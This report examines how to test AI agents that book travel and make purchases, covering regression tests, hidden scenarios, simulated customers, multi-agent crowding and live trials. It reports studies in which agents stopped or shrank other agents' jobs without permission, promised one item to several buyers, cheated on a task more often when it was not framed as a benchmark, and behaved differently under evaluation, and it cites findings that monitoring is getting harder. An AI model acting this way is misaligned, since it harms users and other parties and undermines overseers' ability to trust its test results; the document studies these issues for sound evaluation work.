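AWS advises developers to keep a set of failure tests for every agent and run it automatically whenever the agent's behaviour may have changed. If the agent handles failures worse than before, the system should block the release. Each incident with real customers becomes a new test.

OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* lists what merchants must demonstrate in a test environment, with logs of every request and reply, before they can sell through ChatGPT. They must show that the total changes when the buyer picks another delivery option, that the checkout reports out-of-stock items and declined cards, and that sending the same request twice with the same idempotency key gives the same result. None of these tests covers whether ChatGPT chooses well, whether it tells the user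 about a new total, or what happens when an item's price rises during checkout.

Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* comes closer to a joint test. It suggests that merchants test their sites with several kinds of agent, including chat assistants and agents that control a browser. At the basic level, an agent completes a purchase, and the merchant then triggers errors such as an invalid payment to see whether the agent and site recover. The most advanced level includes checking that the merchant's system rejects purchases the buyer didn't authorise. If an agent misreads the page, the merchant can make the page clearer but can't fix the agent.

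Both sets of tests can therefore miss a price rise. Suppose an airline's system correctly returns a fare of $419 with a warning that the fare was previously $389, and the agent correctly asks the user whenever it sees a warning. Each passes its own test, but if the airline puts the warning in a field that the agent doesn't read, the user never hears about the extra $30. Only a test with the real agent and a copy of the real checkout would reveal this failure.

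### What travel and retail companies have published

Few travel and retail companies publish the results of tests they ran before launch. The most detailed accounts, from Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com, explain methods but give no failure rates for a live agent.

Amazon tests whether its shopping assistant picks the right tool, fills in the right values and makes its calls in the right order. AWS's *Evaluating AI agents* explains that language models generate the test cases from logs of past tool calls. Such a test would catch an agent that confuses two search tools, but it could miss one that calls the correct booking tool with a fare that is ten minutes old. For its customer-service agent, Amazon uses simulated customers to check that each request reaches the right specialist.

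Airbnb's engineers tell teams to run about 100 examples through a prototype, read every output and build tests from the mistakes they find. Their example, which uses fictional numbers, is an assistant that answers questions about a travel platform's policies. ZenML reports that Booking.com compares an agent with simpler systems and deploys it only if the improvement justifies the extra cost and delay. Expedia bases its release checks on the level of risk, according to Note's *Evals are the new PRD*.

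These companies may well test privately for cancelled flights and changed fares. But without published results, customers can't compare the companies' agents, and outsiders can't tell whether a limit such as 1% is normal, strict or lax.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and surrounding software, and it can quickly go out of date. While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their experiments with the simulated shop ACES, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers repeated some of the trials with the same products and instructions.

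With the preview version, a product's odds of being chosen were about 7% lower in the top row of the page than in the bottom row. With the official release, they were about 80% higher. Different products also became the best-selling desk lamp and toilet paper, and one fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points. A developer who had placed important options in the bottom row to suit the preview version would have put them where the official release was less likely to choose them.

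A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran the same trials in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew. Being in that row raised an item's odds of selection by 41% in August and 93% in September. Developers who rent a model from another company should therefore rerun some tests on a schedule, even when they have changed nothing.

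Small edits to instructions and tools also call for a rerun. In ACES, adding one sentence saying the user was price-sensitive more than tripled the weight Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave to price. ZenML reports that vague or obscure tool names clearly reduced task completion in Booking.com's internal experiments, so renaming a tool can affect whether an agent completes its task.

Running thousands of scenarios after every edit would be slow and expensive. Anthropic separates tests of an agent's new abilities from *regression tests*, which check that the agent can still do what it did before and which it should pass almost every time. A developer could run a short regression set after each edit and the full set before a release or a change of model. Girme and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time. If a team switches the model and rewrites the instructions on the same day, either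 change could be the cause of a new failure.

### Keeping some scenarios hidden

After a developer repairs an agent to pass a test, that test may no longer show whether the agent can handle similar problems. Suppose an agent fails the hurricane scenario because it doesn't tell the hotel about the late arrival. The developer adds an instruction to write to the hotel whenever a guest will arrive after 22:00, and the agent passes. The agent may still leave a traveller stranded at a car hire desk that closes at 20:00. A scenario with a hire car would reveal this, provided the developer had not seen that scenario when writing the instruction.

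For the same reason, 300 clean runs on scenarios that the developer has already used for repairs do not support the 1% bound. Those repairs make the agent more likely to pass these scenarios than new ones. People who don't work on the agent can write and hold a separate set for the final test. If an agent passes 98% of the familiar scenarios and 85% of equally difficult hidden ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the familiar ones.

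Even when the test scenarios are hidden, a team that keeps trying can eventually pass by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 scenarios without a failure. If the team makes ten trivial changes and tests the agent on fresh scenarios after each one, the chance of at least one run without a failure is about 40%. The team should therefore count every attempt, including the failed ones.

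Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new test cases from adjustable templates instead of using a fixed set, partly because agents can look up the answers to published tests online. In a simulated airline, a program can change the towns, fares, seat numbers and time of the storm, then search the new data for an acceptable plan. These variations stop agents from relying on memorised answers but all share the template's structure, so people still have to write new kinds of scenario.

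The team also has to understand a failure on a hidden scenario to repair it. The people who hold the set can start by describing the type of mistake, such as "failed to warn a business about a late arrival", without sharing the scenario. If the developers need the full log, that scenario moves to the regression set and a new one replaces it. Someone outside the development team should check the new scenario for errors, since the developers would normally notice a wrong answer key but can't see this one.

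## Where simulated tests and real use differ

Hidden scenarios can show that an agent has learned more than the answers to its own tests. But the simulated airline still doesn't block any agents, its customers explain clearly what they want, and there are usually no other buyers competing for the last seat.

### Getting as far as the payment page

The consultancy Bain used AI tools to try to book travel on the sites of several large European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies. It tested agents that control a browser, the travel agencies' own plug-ins, and model-generated airline links. Bain counted an attempt as successful if the tool reached the payment page. No tool did this reliably, although results were better on the travel agencies' sites than on the airlines'.

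In Bain's account, browser agents regularly got stuck on date pickers and fare selectors. They looped for 10 to 20 minutes, then gave up and sent the user to a travel agency or a price-comparison site. Other attempts ended at CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out automated software), two-factor codes, identity checks, the pages that sell bags and seats, or session time-outs. The account is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. Its definition of success is also generous, because it leaves out failures that happen after the payment page, such as a lost confirmation or a second charge.

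A slow interface also exposes the agent to more price changes. In the UCP Playground experiment, where agents had clean tools, a simple booking took less than a minute. An agent that spends 15 minutes on a date picker will often find that its fare has expired, so it will face a new price far more often than it would in a test with tools.

Some sites don't show agents even their home page. *Get In, Decide, Prove* checked access to 555 merchants' sites with software that openly identified itself as automated. At 105 of them (18.9%), neither a simple program nor an automated browser could read the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retail sites and 43% for travel sites, though the sample included only 35 travel sites. An agent working in the user's own browser may get further because it looks like an ordinary visitor.

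### Airlines that forbid agents

A company can also forbid agents to buy. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines said it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that the ban applies to unauthorised agents from other companies and also covers ticket changes, and that United may cancel any reservation that breaks it. United also has a commercial motive, since its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers.

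The reports conflict on timing. Cross writes that United changed its contract that day, while EconoTimes' *United Plans New Limits on AI Agents Using Its Travel Services* (2026) reports that the airline did not say when the changes would take effect. It is also unclear how far courts will support such bans. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts.

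United's power to cancel bookings matters most for testing. In a typical simulated airline, a correctly bought ticket stays valid unless the script cancels the flight, but United could cancel a correct booking because an agent made it. And if United cancels a flight because of a storm, an unauthorised agent can't rebook the passenger, who has to do it themselves before the remaining seats sell out.

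A developer can add these obstacles to a simulator one at a time: a site that logs the agent out after ten minutes, a code sent to the user's phone, and an airline that refuses agents. When an airline refuses, the agent should tell the user at once and give them the details they need to book by hand. If it poses as a human customer instead, the run should count as a failure, even if it ends with a valid ticket.

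Running the same scenarios through both clean tools and a copied website also helps. If, for example, an agent passes 95% of them with the tools but only 60% on the website, the developer could release it only for sellers that offer a tool connection and keep working on the browser version.

### Simulated customers and real ones

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead, across 165 scenarios with about three conversations per scenario. They tested GPT-5.2 as the agent with both these people and 31 different simulated customers. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

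The customers simulated by GPT-4o were probably easier to serve because they volunteered information and seldom complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer would give a full name, email address and order number.

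Neither a stronger model nor a better prompt reliably made the simulated customer more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to imitate the habits they had seen in people, some of its behavior became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers can make a test too hard as well as too easy. They tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of τ-bench's shop scenarios, chosen so that its success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. Its average with participants in the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%. But it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the scenarios where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

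Some of that mismatch may be due to chance. Each simulated rate came from five runs, and an agent that really succeeds 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five. So some of the "impossible" scenarios were probably just difficult.

Changing the model that played the customer also changed the agent's success rate. Across all 115 shop scenarios, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who needed 70% could reach it by switching the customer model, without improving the agent.

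Within the United States, the agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of conversations) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Differences between the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant.

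Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. A developer shouldn't dismiss these failures as the customer's fault, because the agent may be able to prevent them. For example, if an agent asks whether to pay $419 or take a later flight, and the traveller replies "fine", the agent can ask which one they mean before it pays.

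In both studies, the participants played a role, with no trip or money of their own at stake, and the agent worked for the seller. Neither study shows how someone stranded at an airport would answer an agent's questions. A developer can at least script simulated customers who leave out details, reply late or change their minds. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard scenarios with people to see whether the same agent still performs better. Those people should differ in age and dialect, and the developer should report the results for each group.

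### Wrong answers in the test itself

The people in Zhou and colleagues' study also judged whether the agent had done what they wanted. They considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those scored as passes.

These are not error rates for τ-bench, because customers can be wrong too. A customer told that a refund is on its way can't see that the agent sent it to the wrong card. In other cases, the agent may have found a good solution that the answer key left out. τ-bench does have some faulty answers, which is why Rabanser's team used only part of its airline set.

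Disagreements between customers and the program are a good place to look for mistakes. An expert can read each one and decide whether to correct the answer key, the agent or the agent's message to the customer. The expert should also read a sample of runs that the customer and the program both passed, since developers tend to investigate only failures.

Wrongly passing a bad run is more dangerous than wrongly failing a good one. If the check catches only 80% of unauthorised purchases, 300 runs with none detected put the upper bound on their true rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. The developer can estimate the share the check catches by testing it on deliberately bad runs, as *AGIBenchmark* did.

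### A thousand travellers and 300 seats

Suppose a storm strands 1,000 travellers, and the evening flights have 300 seats left. Each traveller uses a copy of the same agent. It holds a seat on each of the three best flights, asks its user to choose, then books one and releases the other two. In a test with one traveller, this looks prudent because the user gets a choice and can't lose the fare while deciding.

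With 1,000 copies, the first 100 agents hold all 300 seats and the other 900 find nothing. If every user takes 20 minutes to answer, only 100 seats sell in that time. The other 200 then go back on sale, and the next agents hold those in threes. If each agent holds h seats, the number sold after n rounds of 20 minutes is roughly:

Seats sold = 300 × (1 − (1 − 1/h)^n)

| Time since the storm | One seat held per agent | Three seats held per agent |
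|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 300 sold | 100 sold |
| 40 minutes | 300 sold | 167 sold |
| 60 minutes | 300 sold | 211 sold |

After an hour, 789 travellers still have no booking even though 89 seats are unsold, and those seats will be empty if the flights leave then. Repeated searching could also slow the booking system for everyone. If the 900 unlucky agents search every ten seconds, they make 108,000 searches in the first 20 minutes.

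The usual pass mark, whether the agent bought a ticket, is also unsuitable here. At most 30% of the travellers can get a seat, so this check would fail 700 agents even if they all acted perfectly. Those agents should promptly and correctly tell the traveller that they can't get a seat, or find another way to travel. The tester also needs measures for the whole group, such as how many seats go empty, how long agents hold seats they don't use, and whether travellers with urgent reasons get home.

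### What experiments with many agents show

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes fairly close to this case, though no published experiment seems to match it. Its agents schedule appointments at a fully booked medical clinic. Urgent patients call during the morning, each with a deadline. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment, then rebook and notify the patient who lost it. The experiment compares a single agent handling every caller with an arrangement in which each of the 17 to 52 callers has their own agent and the agents can message one another.

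A case succeeds only if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. The table shows the success rates when each patient's information arrived in one call and when it arrived over several.

| Model | One call: single agent | One call: separate agents | Several calls: single agent | Several calls: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
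| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Separate agents did worse in every case, and for most models the gap was much wider when the facts arrived piecemeal. Letting the agents message each other didn't solve the problem. In directly comparable runs, Claude Opus 5 did better without messaging (81.0%) than with it (69.5%), perhaps because its agents could still read shared patient notes.

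The agents often had the facts but failed to act on them. When Claude Opus 5 missed a deadline, it had usually booked the patient on a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. A travel agent could make a similar mistake by accepting tomorrow's flight for someone who has to arrive tonight. Claude Opus 5's success rate with separate agents rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call.

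In another of their experiments, agents shared a computing budget. As the groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models stopped or shrank one another's jobs without permission. An airline's system would prevent the equivalent, which is one passenger's agent canceling a stranger's ticket.

Clinics and shared budgets have no fares or expiring holds, and even 52 agents are far fewer than 1,000. The single agent also has the advantage of seeing every request, which no traveller's agent would. The airline's rebooking system sees every request too, so these results are some reason to let the airline assign seats after a mass cancellation, with travellers' agents stating the travellers' needs and limits.

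Assigning seats centrally raises the question of who should get them. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) points out that current standards let agents find a seller, pay and prove their identity, but don't determine who gets an item that many agents want. Aldridge describes a simulated market in which shopping agents compete for ten headphone products, with one unit of each. Each agent reports how much its user cares about six features, and a rule then assigns all the products at once.

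When the ten shoppers had similar tastes, the rule's output showed that it could not make every shopper better off than a random draw would on average. With four unusual shoppers in the group, the rule achieved 99.1% of the maximum total benefit but left one shopper worse off than the random average. A high total benefit therefore doesn't mean that every traveller does well. Shoppers could also gain by misreporting what they wanted. Similarly, if an airline gave priority to urgent trips, agents would have a reason to call every trip urgent.

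This market tests the rule rather than the agents, which don't search, hold items or retry. The results also come from Aldridge's own working paper. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how agents behave. It simulates second-hand markets of 100 agents each, where accepting an offer does not reserve the item. All five models tested tried to promise one item to several buyers, and did so more often under deadlines. These agents were sellers, but a buyer's agent that holds three seats for one traveller ties up scarce goods just as carelessly.

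A developer can test for crowding by running the same storm with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Most of the crowd can be simple programs that copy the agent's usual behaviour, which keeps the cost down. Limiting each agent to one hold and making it wait longer between searches should reduce crowding, and some randomness might help too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between two resources to finish eight jobs. For one model, giving each agent a different random number made choices vary within groups, and nine of 24 groups finished every job. Random numbers could also spread travellers over equally good flights. The developer still can't know how other companies' agents will behave, so some of the simulated crowd should follow different rules.

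### When an agent recognises the test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects a test, and the developer may find that hard to detect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on tests of models before release. It concludes that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Monitors typically review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The conclusion concerns the oversight of AI agents in general and does not show how often agents recognise shopping tests, where a request for a hotel room may look ordinary. Even an agent that often suspects a test may be unable to tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test in real use too.

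Recognising a test does not always make an agent look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar real situations, where an agent came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's real purpose substantially improved the results, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially worsened them.

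A small experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line mentions behaviour, so it may have hinted at the purpose of the test, which would fit with OpenAI's finding. The result covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

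An agent could guess that the hurricane scenario is a test from its invented towns, round prices and a disaster right after the booking. It might then overspend to arrive on time because it thinks the test is about punctuality, or refuse a good trip because it thinks the test is about thrift. Realistic names and prices make the test harder to recognize, as does mixing in many runs where nothing goes wrong.

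The developer can also measure the effect by repeating some scenarios and telling the agent a false purpose, such as "this tests how quickly you can book". If unauthorised purchases then rise from 1% to 6%, the original 1% depended partly on the agent's guess about the test's purpose. After release, the developer can check more directly by comparing test results with similar real purchases. OpenAI is starting to track this gap for its own agents.

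### Events nobody scripted

Even a realistic script contains only what its author thought of. Before November 2026, few testers would have written a scenario in which an airline cancels a valid ticket because software bought it. Testers can also miss combinations of ordinary events. For example, if the clocks go back during a 24-hour cancellation period, the agent and the airline might calculate deadlines an hour apart.

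A program can easily generate some of these combinations. A list of 20 kinds of event gives 190 possible pairs, which is too many to write by hand. But every event in those pairs comes from the list, and only real use can add a kind that nobody has imagined.

### Limited live trials

The differences between simulated tests and real use are the best argument for a small live trial after simulated testing. If 200 volunteers each let the agent buy one flight a week for four weeks, the trial will cover 800 purchases. If one purchase in 1,000 goes badly wrong, the trial has a 55% chance of including at least one such failure (1 − 0.999^800). If airlines cancel 2% of flights, it will include about 16 cancellations.

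Such a trial is good at finding common problems, such as a date picker the agent can't use. It probably won't include a hurricane, and 200 agents spread over many routes will seldom compete for the same seat, so the developer has to test those situations in the simulator. Volunteers are also likely to be more patient and more used to AI than later customers. The developer should recruit people who aren't, especially because results varied so much by dialect and age in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

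A spending cap of $300 per purchase limits the total at risk across the 800 purchases to $240,000, and the developer can promise to repay any mistake, although a refund can't make up for a missed wedding. The agent could still buy the same $240 ticket twice, so each trip needs a total limit as well. A cap could also stop the agent from buying the last seat home if it costs $350, so the traveller needs a quick way to raise the limit.

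Human approval works best for mistakes that the user can see, such as a wrong date. It seems less reliable for hidden mistakes, since some customers were satisfied with conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures. Approval can also be slowest when speed matters most, as with the 1,000 travellers, where waiting for users to answer kept seats off the market.

A sensible trial would begin with the agent preparing each purchase and the volunteer making it. The developer should record every proposal, including the rejected ones. If volunteers turn down 8% of proposals because the fare is over their limit, the agent isn't ready to buy on its own, even though nobody has lost money. The next stage could let the agent make refundable purchases with approval, and a later stage could let it make small purchases without approval. Any duplicate or unauthorised purchase should pause the trial until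 the developer has found the cause and added a test scenario for it.

A trial like this is well justified if the simulated tests come first. Without them, volunteers would lose time and money to failures that the developer could have found in simulation with only some computing time. The developer also needs the sellers' permission, because an airline with a rule like United's could cancel the volunteers' tickets.
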